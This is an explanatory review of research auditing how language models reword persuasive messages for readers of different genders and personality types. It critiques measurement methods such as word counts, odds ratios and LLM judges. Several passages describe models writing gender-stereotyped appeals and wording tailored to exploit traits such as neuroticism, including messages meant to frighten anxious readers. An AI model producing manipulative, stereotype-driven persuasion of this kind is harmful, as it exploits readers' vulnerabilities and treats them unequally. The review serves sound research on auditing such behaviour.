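# How language models change their wording when they tailor persuasive text to an audience

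## Persuasion, tailoring and the features of language involved

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Llama, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People use these models to draft persuasive messages, such as a request to a boss, an advertisement or a political appeal. When the user mentions who will read the message, the model tends to word it differently.

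Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*. They asked Meta's Llama 3.3 for a persuasive message inviting the user's sibling to learn a new language together, once with the word "male" before "sibling" and once with "female". The model wrote "Hey bro" to the brother and called the language "a game-changer for our careers". It wrote "I'd love for you to join me" to the sister and offered "quality time together" as the attraction instead. Much else stayed the same, including the phrase "fun and motivating with a study buddy" and the mention of new cultures.

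A model can adapt its wording in this way without any change to the model itself. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on all the text so far, including the user's prompt. With "female sibling" in the prompt, "bro" becomes very unlikely and "love" somewhat more likely. Each token the model generates is added to the text and affects the probabilities of later ones, so a small difference at the start can grow over a few sentences. The model learns these probabilities from a vast amount of human writing and from later training on answers that people preferred, so it can reproduce habits of address that nobody asked for.

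The description of the reader can be a single word, as with the siblings, or something more clinical. In *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024) told models to convince somebody with, for instance, a high level of neuroticism. The rest of the prompt can also affect the wording. Pauli and colleagues told their models to act as "a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups", which more or less invites them to treat the groups differently. Because models usually pick at random among the likely words, even two runs of the same prompt will differ. Establishing a difference between audiences therefore takes many pairs of messages, although a single pair can illustrate one.

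### Tailored, generic and mismatched messages

Tailoring means writing a message to suit stated or inferred attributes of its reader. An attribute is stated if the user types it, as in "my sister", and inferred if a person or program guesses it, for example from the reader's posts. Many researchers call tailoring "personalisation". Some use the term "tailoring" more narrowly. *Flattening the COVID-19 curve*, a paper on health messages, uses it only for the characteristics of one individual and uses "targeting" for groups. The broader definition given here covers both.

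Microtargeting is the practice of sending different tailored messages to narrow groups, usually in politics or advertising. The notorious case is Cambridge Analytica, which worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, the company's chief executive publicly claimed that it had swayed voters by inferring their personality traits from their online behaviour and then crafting messages to exploit those traits. The company closed in 2018 after investigations in several countries.

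Researchers compare a tailored message with either a generic or a mismatched one. A generic message is written without any information about the reader. A mismatched message is tailored to a different kind of reader, such as a text beginning "Hey bro" sent to a sister. If a tailored message beats a mismatched one, the fit may have helped, or the misfit may have put people off. Separating these effects requires a comparison with a generic message or no message at all.

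### Persuasive language and persuasive effect

Persuasive language is wording intended to influence, whether or not it succeeds. A persuasive effect is a measured change in a reader's attitude, belief or behaviour. Pauli and colleagues study persuasive language as a style of writing and don't consider whether it succeeds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), considers only outcomes in people and excludes studies that measure only the text.

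Text can be full of persuasive language and still fail to persuade. Suppose a leaflet says, "You must get your flu vaccine today. Every doctor agrees, doses are running out, and there is no excuse for waiting." It contains a command, an appeal to authority, urgency and no expression of doubt, so by almost any count it is rich in persuasive language. It may also annoy people so much that they stay at home. Psychologists call this response reactance: a person who feels that a message threatens their freedom to choose pushes back against it. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, which pools 33 studies, found that strongly freedom-threatening wording raised anger (r = .21), negative thoughts (r = .17) and reactance itself (r = .20) compared with milder wording. Here r is a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so these effects are modest but real. Petrova (2026),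 in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, describes a synthesis that traced the effects of forceful wording through to persuasion and found that it makes persuasion less likely.

Conversely, a text with hardly any persuasive language could still persuade people. For example, "The clinic on the corner gives free flu jabs until seven" might fill the waiting room.

### Four groups of features

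A linguistic feature is any property of a text that somebody can count or rate. The features that matter for persuasion fall roughly into four groups: lexical, syntactic, emotional and rhetorical.

Lexical features concern the choice of words. The simplest measure is the share of a text's words that appear on a given list. In the software Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues used, the achievement list includes "work", "better" and "win", and the interpersonal conflict list includes "fight" and "attack". Other lexical features include the share of long words, the variety of the vocabulary, words that weaken a claim (hedges such as "might" and "perhaps") and words that strengthen it (certainty markers such as "will" and "must").

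Syntactic features concern how the writer builds sentences, including their length and whether they are statements, questions or commands. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) includes two Facebook advertisements for the same puzzle game. The company's usual text was a command: "Grab the latest puzzle shooter now!" The researchers' version, meant for introverts, was a question: "How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The advertisements differ in tone as well as grammar.

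Emotional features are the feelings a text names or stirs up. They include anxiety words ("worry", "fear", "afraid") and a generally positive tone. Counting words catches only part of this. For example, "The test results are back. Call me tonight" could frighten a reader but contains no word from an anxiety list.

Rhetorical features concern the kind of appeal, and spotting them takes judgement. The oldest scheme is Aristotle's. Logos is an appeal to reasoning, facts and practical benefits; pathos is an appeal to emotion; ethos is an appeal to the speaker's credibility. A modern scheme comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who described six principles of influence. Applied to the request for a sibling's company in a language class, they might sound like this:

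| Principle | What it draws on | An invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | "I came to your pottery course, remember." |
| Commitment and consistency | Sticking to earlier promises, values or behaviour | "You've said every January that you'd do this." |
| Liking | Warmth, compliments, similarity | "There's nobody I'd rather be bad at Spanish with." |
| Authority | Experts, rules, recognised institutions | "The university's own teachers recommend this class." |
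| Scarcity | Urgency or limited supply | "There are two places left." |
| Social proof | What other people are doing | "Half the street has signed up." |

Much of the research on gender also distinguishes agentic language, which is about achievement, assertion and independence, from communal language, which is about warmth, care and relationships. The distinction comes from the psychologist David Bakan's work in the 1960s. The careers in the brother's message are agentic and the quality time in the sister's is communal, and Pauli and colleagues found the same pattern across the models they tested.

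These groups of features overlap. "Must", for example, marks certainty, often turns a sentence into a command, and can carry a claim to authority. Pauli and colleagues state that their categories are not mutually exclusive. So if ten features differ between two audiences in a study, a few word changes could account for several of those differences.

### The Big Five and the matching hypothesis

Much of the work on tailoring describes readers by their personality, nearly always using the Big Five, a set of traits each scored on a scale from low to high. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues used earlier research to compile the kinds of wording that should persuade people who score high on each trait.

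| Trait | A high scorer tends to be | Wording expected to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | Imaginative, curious, fond of variety | Complex, emotional, creative text |
| Conscientiousness | Organised, responsible, set on goals | Words about achievement; an analytical style |
| Extraversion | Sociable and assertive | Words about people and social life |
| Agreeableness | Trusting, tolerant, respectful | Positive emotion and no talk of conflict |
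| Neuroticism | Prone to anxiety and other negative emotions | Words of anxiety, sadness or anger |

The right-hand column lists predictions based on the matching hypothesis, the claim that a message works better when it fits its reader's traits. The idea is common in the field. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* quotes a standard textbook's statement that "the persuader moves the message to the receiver", not the other way round.

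The idea of tailoring persuasion to an audience goes back in psychology at least to the 1950s, when a group of theorists argued that attitudes serve a purpose for the person who holds them, and that the way to change an attitude is to address its purpose. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea from those theorists to experiments by Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono in 1985. They found that people who watch closely how they come across to others responded better to appeals about social standing, while people who don't responded better to appeals about a product's quality.

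In *Personalized Persuasion*, Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012) wrote five advertisements for one product, each aimed at one of the Big Five personality traits, and had 324 people rate them. People rated an advertisement more highly the better it fitted their own personality. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*, the product was a mobile phone, and the point of using personality was that it cuts across the demographic groups advertisers usually aim at. The survey did not test whether people would buy the phone.

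Matz and colleagues studied how people behaved in response to Facebook advertisements. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used Likes as a proxy. From a database of millions of people's personality scores and Facebook Likes, they picked the Likes most typical of each end of a trait. Liking "Stargate" suggested that a person was introverted, and liking "Making People Laugh" suggested that they were extraverted. Across three campaigns, the advertisements reached about 3.7 million people.

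In the first campaign, women saw beauty advertisements written for extraverts or for introverts. Those whose advertisement matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy, with about 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached, compared with about 10 when it didn't match. Matching did not change the click rate, which was 0.33% either way. The second campaign, for a crossword app, tailored advertisements to openness, and matching raised both clicks (1.38 times) and installations (1.31 times). Nearly all of the gain in installations came from people low in openness, who installed the app at a rate of 0.96% after the matching advertisement and 0.41% after the other. People high in openness responded about equally to both. In the third campaign, for the puzzle game, the question written for introverts drew 1.3 times the clicks of the usual command.

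Eckles and colleagues soon pointed out that Facebook's own algorithms help decide which members of an audience see which advertisement. Two versions aimed at the same audience may therefore reach different people, and this may explain a difference in sales better than the wording does. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that this can threaten field studies in general but argued that it was very unlikely to explain their own results. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) reports the same uneven delivery in the tools that platforms offer advertisers for comparing two advertisements. Field campaigns like these are good evidence of which campaign sold more, but weaker evidence that the wording caused the difference.

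Laboratory experiments avoid that problem. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues pooled 702 experiments in which researchers matched messages to people's motives, including their values, goals and personality. Matching improved persuasion by r = .20 on average, while earlier reviews of matching to other characteristics, such as a reader's age or beliefs about risk, had mostly found effects below .10. The effects varied widely. They were larger when researchers matched the message to a situation rather than a lasting trait, when they induced the motive rather than measured it, and when the comparison message clashed with the reader's motives. These conditions don't favor tailoring to a stranger's personality, because the sender has to work with a lasting trait, has to measure or guess it, and would otherwise have sent a generic message rather than a clashing one.

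Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) tested the point about clashing messages in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*. They showed each of 1,101 Americans one of three advertisements for an invented charity working on crime, with liberal, conservative or politically neutral appeals. According to their regression results, strongly liberal readers rated the charity about a quarter of a standard deviation higher after the liberal version than after the neutral one, and about 1.3 standard deviations lower after the conservative one. Strongly conservative readers rated it about a third of a standard deviation higher after the conservative version than after the neutral one, and about three quarters of a standard deviation lower after the liberal one. On those figures, a sender guessing whether a reader is strongly liberal or strongly conservative would need to be right nearly four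 times in five to do better than with the neutral message. People in the political middle liked both partisan versions less than the neutral one.

A more basic objection to microtargeting is that it depends on different groups responding differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that some researchers dispute that they do, though most scholars still think microtargeting works. If a strong argument moves everyone by about the same amount, tailoring can add little. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) agrees that matching usually helps, but also collects cases where it backfired. Language models have made tailored text easier to produce, but they have not settled the question. The first experiment of *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*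 used model-written messages about smartwatches and flu vaccines, and the only combination of trait and topic for which matching worked was conscientiousness and the vaccine.

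## How changes in persuasive language are measured

Researchers need to know whether tailoring changes a model's wording before they ask whether the tailored wording persuades anyone. They usually check with a text audit, in which they name different readers in the prompt and compare the messages the model returns, without testing those messages on people. To compare hundreds of messages, they have to turn each one into numbers. Some count words, some run programs that recognise tone, and some ask another language model to compare the texts. All of these methods produce errors, some large enough to affect the results.

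### Word shares

The achievement and conflict word lists described earlier come from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), software that calculates what percentage of a text's words appear on each of its lists. If six words of a 300-word message are on the anxiety list, the message scores 2% for anxiety.

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues used these percentages to compare messages for people low and high in each personality trait. For each model, they fitted the equation

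feature = β₀ + β₁ × level

where the level is 0 for "low" and 1 for "high". With only two levels, β₁ is simply the difference between the two averages. For neuroticism and anxiety words, it came to 0.41 percentage points. In a 300-word message, that is 0.0041 × 300, or about 1.2 extra words.

Even this figure probably overstates the change, because it averages only the nine of 19 models whose difference was statistically significant, and selecting on significance favours large differences. The standard error printed next to it, 0.12, is for a typical single model, not the average.

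Word counts ignore context. *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025), a review of LIWC's use in research on software developers, gives the example "This is not good", which LIWC scores as positive emotion because it contains "good". Similarly, "There is nothing to be afraid of" adds as much to the anxiety score as "You should be afraid". A writer tailoring text to an anxious reader might well try to reassure them, which would raise the anxiety score just as trying to frighten them would. The review notes that a large body of text makes up for some of these errors, but this applies only to random errors, not to errors that are more common for one audience than for another.

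Examples from Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues show two further problems. The answer with the highest anxiety score, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tries to frighten its reader about climate change, but it opens with "To appeal to a highly neurotic male", a remark to the user that no recipient should see. LIWC counts those words too. The answer with the highest anger score, from GPT-4 Turbo, is a calm numbered list of arguments for the death penalty, with advice to present them in a "non-confrontational manner". The angry words probably came from the subject. Raw percentages are therefore a poor measure of tone, though comparing messages on the same subject removes most of the second problem.

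LIWC percentages are also hard to compare across languages. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026), a study of how depressed people speak and write, found that LIWC covered a smaller share of the words in the Chinese texts than in the English interviews, and that this share varied more among the Chinese texts.

### Odds ratios

A second way to compare word use is the odds ratio, which shows how much more typical a word or category is of one set of texts than of another. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) used it on short climate messages that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote for men and women in four age groups.

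Islam illustrates the method with the adjective "driven", which in the example makes up 25 of the 500 adjectives in messages to men and 10 of the 600 in messages to women. The formula adds 1 to each count, so that a word missing from one side doesn't cause a division by zero:

- Odds for men: (25 + 1) / (500 − 25 + 1) = 26/476 = 0.0546
- Odds for women: (10 + 1) / (600 − 10 + 1) = 11/591 = 0.0186
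- Odds ratio: 0.0546 / 0.0186 = 2.93

Islam mistakenly prints 2.47. The error affects only the illustration, but it could mislead anyone who checks their code against the example. A value of 1 would mean that "driven" was equally typical of both sets, and a value below 1 would mean that it was more typical of messages to women.

The odds ratio becomes unreliable when counts are small. Suppose each set has 40 relevant words, and one category appears twice for men and never for women. The odds ratio is then (3/39) / (1/41), or about 3.2, based on only two words.

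Islam's first experiment had only 16 messages per model, and its results for age look wrong. For GPT-4o, the categories of coldness, dependence, frailty, incompetence and risk all have exactly the same four values, between 0.02 and 0.04, which suggests that words from these lists never occurred. But the stated formula would then give each age group a value of about 3, because the other three groups together have about three times as many words. Warmth is above 1 for all four age groups, although at least one group should normally be at or below the average. The printed values don't seem to come from the stated formula, and they are poor evidence about how models write for different ages.

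The choice of word lists can also predetermine the result. Islam's masculine list includes "man", "guy" and "dude", and the feminine list includes "woman", "lady" and "girl". A message that simply addresses its reader as a man or a woman therefore scores as stereotyped.

### The Persuasion Bias Index

Islam also proposes a single number for how forceful a message is, the Persuasion Bias Index. It is the sum of three parts:

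- Agency: (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) / (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs), using an existing dictionary of verbs that present their subject as more or less in control.
- Certainty: (certainty markers − hedges) / (certainty markers + hedges).
- Imperatives: the number of commands × 0.1.

The first two parts run from −1 to 1. For example, one message Mistral wrote for women aged 25 to 44 begins "Join the future!" and includes "let's lead the nation" and "we can power our homes and careers". It scores −1 for agency, −1 for certainty and 0.2 for imperatives. This adds up to −1.8, which ranks it among the least forceful messages in the set, though few readers would call it timid. The certainty score is −1 because Islam counts "can" as a hedge, along with "might" and "perhaps", even though "we can" is a boast here.

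The program appears to have counted some nouns as verbs. A message containing "We've seen storms worsen" has the top agency score of 1, seemingly because of "storms". In another message with the top score, Islam highlights "waves", from "sun, wind, and waves". "Storm" and "wave" can both be verbs, so the program presumably matched words by spelling without checking their grammatical role. These messages are at most about 50 words long and often contain only one or two listed verbs, so a single error can move the agency score from 0 to 1, which changes the index as much as ten imperatives would.

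The published averages look wrong too, though here there is an innocent explanation. For GPT-4o's messages to women, the index averages 0.33. Its parts, with the imperatives scaled, add up to 0.47. The appendix shows that only 298 of GPT-4o's 440 messages contained any verb from the agency dictionary. The printed agency average leaves out the other messages, while the index counts them as 0. If half of the 298 messages were to women, the figures agree:

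| Part | Printed average | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.4228 | 0.4228 × 149/220 = 0.286 |
| Certainty | −0.1864 | −0.186 |
| Imperatives | 2.3455 | 2.3455 × 0.1 = 0.235 |
| Total | | 0.335 (printed as 0.3345) |

The same correction works for the other two models. It also shows that the agency part contributes little to the index for Llama, which used a listed verb in only 70 of its 440 messages. Differences in Llama's index are therefore mostly differences in certainty, and depend heavily on how often the model wrote "can".

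Islam checked that the index measures something other than a pleasant tone and found that its correlation with a standard sentiment score was never above 0.13. Nobody compared the index with readers' impressions of which messages were forceful. Because forceful wording can provoke reactance, a message with a higher "persuasion" score might well persuade fewer people.

### Embedding tests and classifiers

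An embedding represents a word as a long list of numbers, which a program adjusts until words that occur in similar contexts have similar numbers. The Word Embedding Association Test uses embeddings to compare two sets of words. For each word in the sets, it takes its average similarity to one list, such as career words, and subtracts its average similarity to another, such as family words. It then compares the results for the two sets.

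Islam ran the test on the ten nouns most typical of messages to men and the ten most typical of messages to women. A positive score means that the men's nouns are closer to "office" and "salary", and the women's to "home" and "marriage". The scores were 0.08 for GPT-4o, 0.18 for Llama and 0.22 for Mistral. But Llama's nouns for men include "man", "gentleman", "guy" and "dude", and its nouns for women include "mother", "sister" and "lady", which already have these associations in ordinary writing. GPT-4o, which had the lowest score, has only one such word in its two lists, "woman". The test may therefore largely reflect how the models address their readers, rather than how they write about energy.

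Classifiers trained on examples that people have labelled can score a new text as a whole. Islam used one trained on Yahoo Answers posts to measure formality, and another trained on GoEmotions, Google's collection of Reddit comments, to give each text a probability for each of 27 emotions and "neutral". These classifiers may be less accurate on slogans about solar panels, which are a different sort of writing.

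To compare audiences, Islam divides the difference between their average scores by its standard error. This shows whether the difference is likely to be due to chance, but not whether it is big enough to notice. In one comparison, the classifier found almost no nervousness in Llama's messages addressed to women (an average score of 0.0012) or to men (0.0008), yet the difference had a p-value below .001.

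With 28 labels, three models and two themes, there are 168 possible comparisons between men and women, and about eight should pass the usual .05 threshold by chance. Islam lists 25 that pass, so most of these differences are probably real, but there is no way to tell which ones.

### Language models as judges

Affection and appeals to a shared identity are hard to measure by counting, so many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts. Pauli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments. They made two versions of each, such as "Write a persuasive message asking my female coworker to swap lunch shifts with me" and the same sentence with "male" instead of "female". They collected each model's answers to both versions, then had GPT-4o score the difference between the two answers on 19 categories. A score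 of 3 means that the first text has much more of a quality, −3 means that the second does, and 0 means that they are the same.

Judges sometimes favour whichever text comes first, so Pauli and colleagues ran each comparison again with the texts in the opposite order. They then subtracted the second score from the first and halved the result. Suppose the judge gives a score of 2 for affection when the message to the woman comes first and −1 when it comes second. Both scores mean that the message to her is more affectionate, and the final score is (2 − (−1)) / 2 = 1.5. If the judge had simply favoured the first text by one point each time, the final score would be (1 − 1) / 2 = 0.

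For each category, D is the mean difference across all pairs. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance, which shows whether D could be due to chance. To compare whole models, Pauli and colleagues drop the minus signs and add up the 19 values of D. If D were 0.8 for affection, −0.5 for directness and 0.1 for formality, those three categories would contribute 1.4 to the total gap.

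This total is useful for ranking models, but its size is hard to interpret. Because the categories overlap, one warm phrase can count several times. Random variation also adds to the total, because positive and negative differences can't cancel out once their signs are dropped. For example, if individual scores had a standard deviation of 1, 150 pairs with no real difference between them would still produce a total of about 1.2.

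The judge was also told to avoid 0 where possible and to pick one text if there was "any minor difference". It scored only 6% of Llama 3.3's message pairs as the same in all 19 categories. When the two texts were swapped, its scores stayed consistent in about 75% of cases for messages and 81% for arguments. A judge that reports such small differences detects faint patterns over many pairs, but its score for any one pair is weak evidence.

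Pauli and colleagues checked the judge more thoroughly than most researchers do, mainly using Llama 3.3's answers. A second judge, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranked the 19 differences in much the same order as GPT-4o did, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. The two models could still share a bias because they were trained on similar text.

The judge might also have rated texts as warm simply because they contained the word "woman". To check this, the researchers replaced gendered words with neutral ones by hand and ran the comparison again. The results barely changed, with correlations of 0.99 for both messages and arguments. This is a weak test for messages, because only about one in eight originally contained a gendered word. It is a stronger test for arguments, where 98% of those aimed at women and 73% of those aimed at men did. Even without gendered words, though,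 a phrase such as "reproductive rights" in an argument for votes at 16 strongly hints at the audience.

In the most important check, seven volunteers compared the messages and 11 paid workers compared the arguments, without being told which audience each text was for. To keep the task manageable, the researchers replaced the 19 categories with two questions: which text was warmer or more emotional, and which was more direct or practical. On average, people saw the same pattern as the judge, but they often disagreed about individual pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was as low as 0.09. (The paper gives the top of the range as "20.2", presumably a misprint for 0.202.) The check therefore supports the broad contrast between warm and direct language, but not each of the 19 categories.

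For languages other than English, Pauli and colleagues translated the texts into English and had the judge score them again. The total gap changed by less than 20% in every language except Vietnamese, where it changed by 52%.

Other research shows why such checks are needed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on comparisons that people had already made. On one well-known set, GPT-4o agreed with people 83% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa removes:

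κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. It ranked eighth of the 21 judges on that set and 18th on another, so good performance on one task does little to predict performance on another. A consistent judge can also be biased. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, almost always repeated their verdicts when asked again, but clearly favoured texts in one position.

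*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes another bias, models' tendency to prefer text they wrote themselves. In Pauli and colleagues' study, both messages in a pair come from the same model, so this preference should largely cancel out. It would be a serious problem if GPT-4o were comparing an OpenAI model's message with one by Llama.

### The choice of baseline

Measuring tailoring also requires a baseline to compare the tailored text with. Human writing is a poor baseline because models write differently from people even when they know nothing about the reader.

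Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after feedback from an expert, and the researchers asked three language models to revise the same drafts with the same feedback. The students' own revisions usually changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models used 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. Even when told to make minimal edits, they used at least 40% more adjectives. When asked for general revisions, they also used more positive and more negative words, and their essays scored higher on LIWC's measure of analytical style.

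If a researcher compares a message that a model wrote for an anxious reader with one that a human volunteer wrote, the model's message might well contain more negative words even if the reader's anxiety had no effect on its wording.

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, show how large such differences are in persuasive text. They took 1,500 persuasive English texts by people: 500 from news articles, 500 from diplomats' posts on X and 500 from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. Four language models then produced four versions of each:

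- a paraphrase that kept the same level of persuasion;
- a rewrite with subtler persuasion;
- a rewrite with stronger persuasion;
- a new persuasive text based on a one-sentence summary.

The English texts and similar material in five other languages make up Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 texts. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English ones and agreed that 88% were persuasive, faithful to the original content and in line with the instructions.

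The researchers then measured 196 features of the English texts, such as punctuation, sentence structure and the variety of words. For each feature, they subtracted the value for the human text from the value for the model's version. They divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences to get a paired Cohen's d.

The largest differences were often in vocabulary. One measure was the number of different content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) relative to the length of the text. For GPT-4.1 Mini, d was 0.82 for paraphrases and 1.41 for new texts. If the differences follow a bell curve, the model's version had the higher value in about four out of five pairs for paraphrases and more than nine out of ten for new texts. Text length can't explain the result for paraphrases, because shorter texts tend to repeat fewer words and the paraphrases were on average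 slightly longer than the originals. The models also repeated themselves less and used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of".

Other features depended on the instructions. When asked for stronger persuasion, models used more comparatives and superlatives ("more", "best"). When asked for subtlety, they wrote "might" more often and relied more on plain statements. New texts contained many more commands than the human ones, with a d of 1.25 for Google's Gemma 3. An auditor who used human writing as the baseline could mistake any of these habits for tailoring. Modzelewski and colleagues don't try to separate the features of persuasion from the general differences between models and people. That would also require model-written versions of unpersuasive texts.

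They also tested how well language models could tell persuasive texts from unpersuasive ones. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are persuasive with the share of persuasive texts that are flagged. Compared with human texts, F1 was on average 0.7% lower for paraphrases, 20% lower for subtle rewrites, 5% higher for versions with stronger persuasion and 10% higher for new texts. On the news texts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 0.74 for the human versions to 0.40 for the subtle ones. The pattern was the same in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

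Half of the texts were persuasive, so a detector that flagged every text would score 0.67. None of the four detectors did noticeably better than that on the Reddit texts written by people. LLM judges may have similar trouble with tailored messages. If a model writes more subtly for one audience than for another, a judge could report a drop in persuasive language that is only harder to detect.

The safest baseline for tailoring is therefore text the same model writes on the same subject with the same instructions. Pauli and colleagues, Islam, and Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues all make this kind of comparison, so the model's general writing habits affect both sides. But their designs don't include a generic message. If a model writes more warmly to a sister than to a brother, a third prompt that just says "sibling" would show whether it is adding warmth for her or removing it for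 him.

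## Audits of messages written for a personality type

In November 2024, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of how models adjust persuasive text to a reader's personality. Newer models have since replaced the 19 they tested, but the study still seems to be the most complete count of how the wording changes.

### The prompts and the expected links

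Every prompt followed the same template. It described somebody the user wants to convince, gave that person's current answer to a political question, and asked for arguments to change their mind. The researchers varied six things:

- the person's gender (female or male);
- a Big Five trait;
- the level of that trait (low, medium or high);
- the question (whether to allow the death penalty, gay marriage or abortion, whether illegal immigration in America is wrong, and whether human activity is a substantial cause of climate change);
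- the answer (yes or no);
- the type of argument (emotional or rational).

That makes 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 600 combinations. Each model received each combination once, for a total of 11,400 prompts.

Four of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo through GPT-4o), four from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 series, three from Mistral AI, two from Meta's Llama 3 series and six from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 series. The smallest Qwen scored 35% on a common test of knowledge, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7%. The models did not complete about a fifth of the tasks, and the researchers excluded those.

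They then chose 13 features from LIWC, the word-counting software, and paired them with the traits. Two features appear twice, which gives 15 expected links:

| Trait | Features expected to respond |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Negative emotion, anxiety, anger, sadness |
| Openness to experience | Cognitive processes ("think", "know"), analytical thinking, achievement, uniqueness (how varied the vocabulary is) |
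| Conscientiousness | Achievement, drives (words about motives), analytical thinking |
| Extraversion | Social behaviour ("say", "care"), social referents ("you", "we", "she") |
| Agreeableness | Positive emotion, interpersonal conflict |

The expected links between personality traits and wording come from earlier psychology, much of which has little to do with persuasion. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues cite an experiment on bodily responses to frightening films for neuroticism, and research on how followers react to angry leaders for agreeableness. No readers reported whether the models' messages persuaded them. An expected link therefore shows that a model changed its wording in a way psychologists might predict, but not that the wording is persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes in its summary of the field that evidence from readers is mixed.

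### Which parts of the prompt mattered

The analysis had two stages. In the first, the researchers used random forests to look for the parts of the prompt that affected each feature. A random forest is a program that predicts a number by averaging the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a short series of questions, such as "Did the prompt ask for emotional arguments?" followed by "Did it mention neuroticism?". The program builds each tree from a different random sample of the data, so the trees make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of these out. The researchers trained a separate forest for each combination of model and feature, with 100 trees of up to five questions in a row. Each forest predicted its feature, such as the share of anxiety words, from the gender, trait, level and type of argument in the prompt.

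A forest's prediction depends on several inputs at once, so the researchers used Shapley values to divide the credit among them. Suppose messages contain 0.5% anxiety words on average, and the forest predicts 0.9% for a prompt that mentions neuroticism and asks for emotional arguments. With only the neuroticism as input, it would predict 0.7%, and with only the emotional arguments, 0.6%. Neuroticism adds 0.2 points if it comes first (0.7 − 0.5) and 0.3 if it comes second (0.9 − 0.6), so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25. The emotional arguments get 0.15 by the same method, and the two Shapley values add up to the 0.4-point difference between the prediction and the average message.

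The researchers counted a link as present in a model if the expected trait was the most important for that feature. Five of the 15 links were present in at least 30% of the models: anxiety and negative emotion for neuroticism, achievement for conscientiousness, and cognitive processes and uniqueness for openness. None of the links for extraversion or agreeableness reached that level. No model showed more than seven links. GPT-4 Turbo responded most to the personality in the prompt and Mixtral 8x7B least.

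This test is lenient, because some trait has to come first even if personality makes no difference. The paper doesn't specify what a trait had to beat. Presumably it was only the other four traits, since the request for emotional or rational arguments would otherwise have easily ranked first on emotional words. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), an audit of 12 models, found that asking for emotional persuasion produced more emotional wording than a baseline prompt. If a trait had to beat only the other four, it would come first by chance in about four of the 19 models. It would come first in six or more, enough to pass 30%, about one time in six, so two or three of 15 links would pass even if none were real. The best model's seven links are not very impressive either. Chance alone would produce three on average, and at least one of the 19 models would reach seven about 30% of the time.

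The first stage also counts a link whether the trait raises or lowers the feature. Cognitive processes passed even though these words became rarer for open readers, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The trait input covers all three levels, so a message to somebody with low neuroticism counts as a neuroticism message. A model that avoided anxious words whenever the prompt mentioned neuroticism could pass this stage.

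### Readers high and low in a trait

The second stage addresses both problems. For the five surviving links, the researchers ran the regression described earlier on the "high" and "low" messages, then averaged the results from only the models with a significant difference. The last column below gives a more cautious average across all 19 models, which assumes no change in the others.

| Trait | Feature | Change from low to high | Printed standard error | Significant models | Average if the other models showed no change |
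|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Anxiety | 0.41 | 0.12 | 9 | 0.19 |
| Neuroticism | Negative emotion | 0.56 | 0.17 | 6 | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | Achievement | 0.44 | 0.17 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Openness | Cognitive processes | −1.76 | 0.73 | 2 | −0.19 |
| Openness | Uniqueness | −0.013 | 0.006 | 1 | −0.001 |

The changes are in percentage points, except for uniqueness, which has its own scale. The largest, the fall of 1.76 points, amounts to about five fewer words such as "think" and "know" in a 300-word message. The figures in the last column are probably too low, because some models that missed the cut-off will have changed a little in the same direction. The true averages for neuroticism and conscientiousness most likely lie between the two columns.

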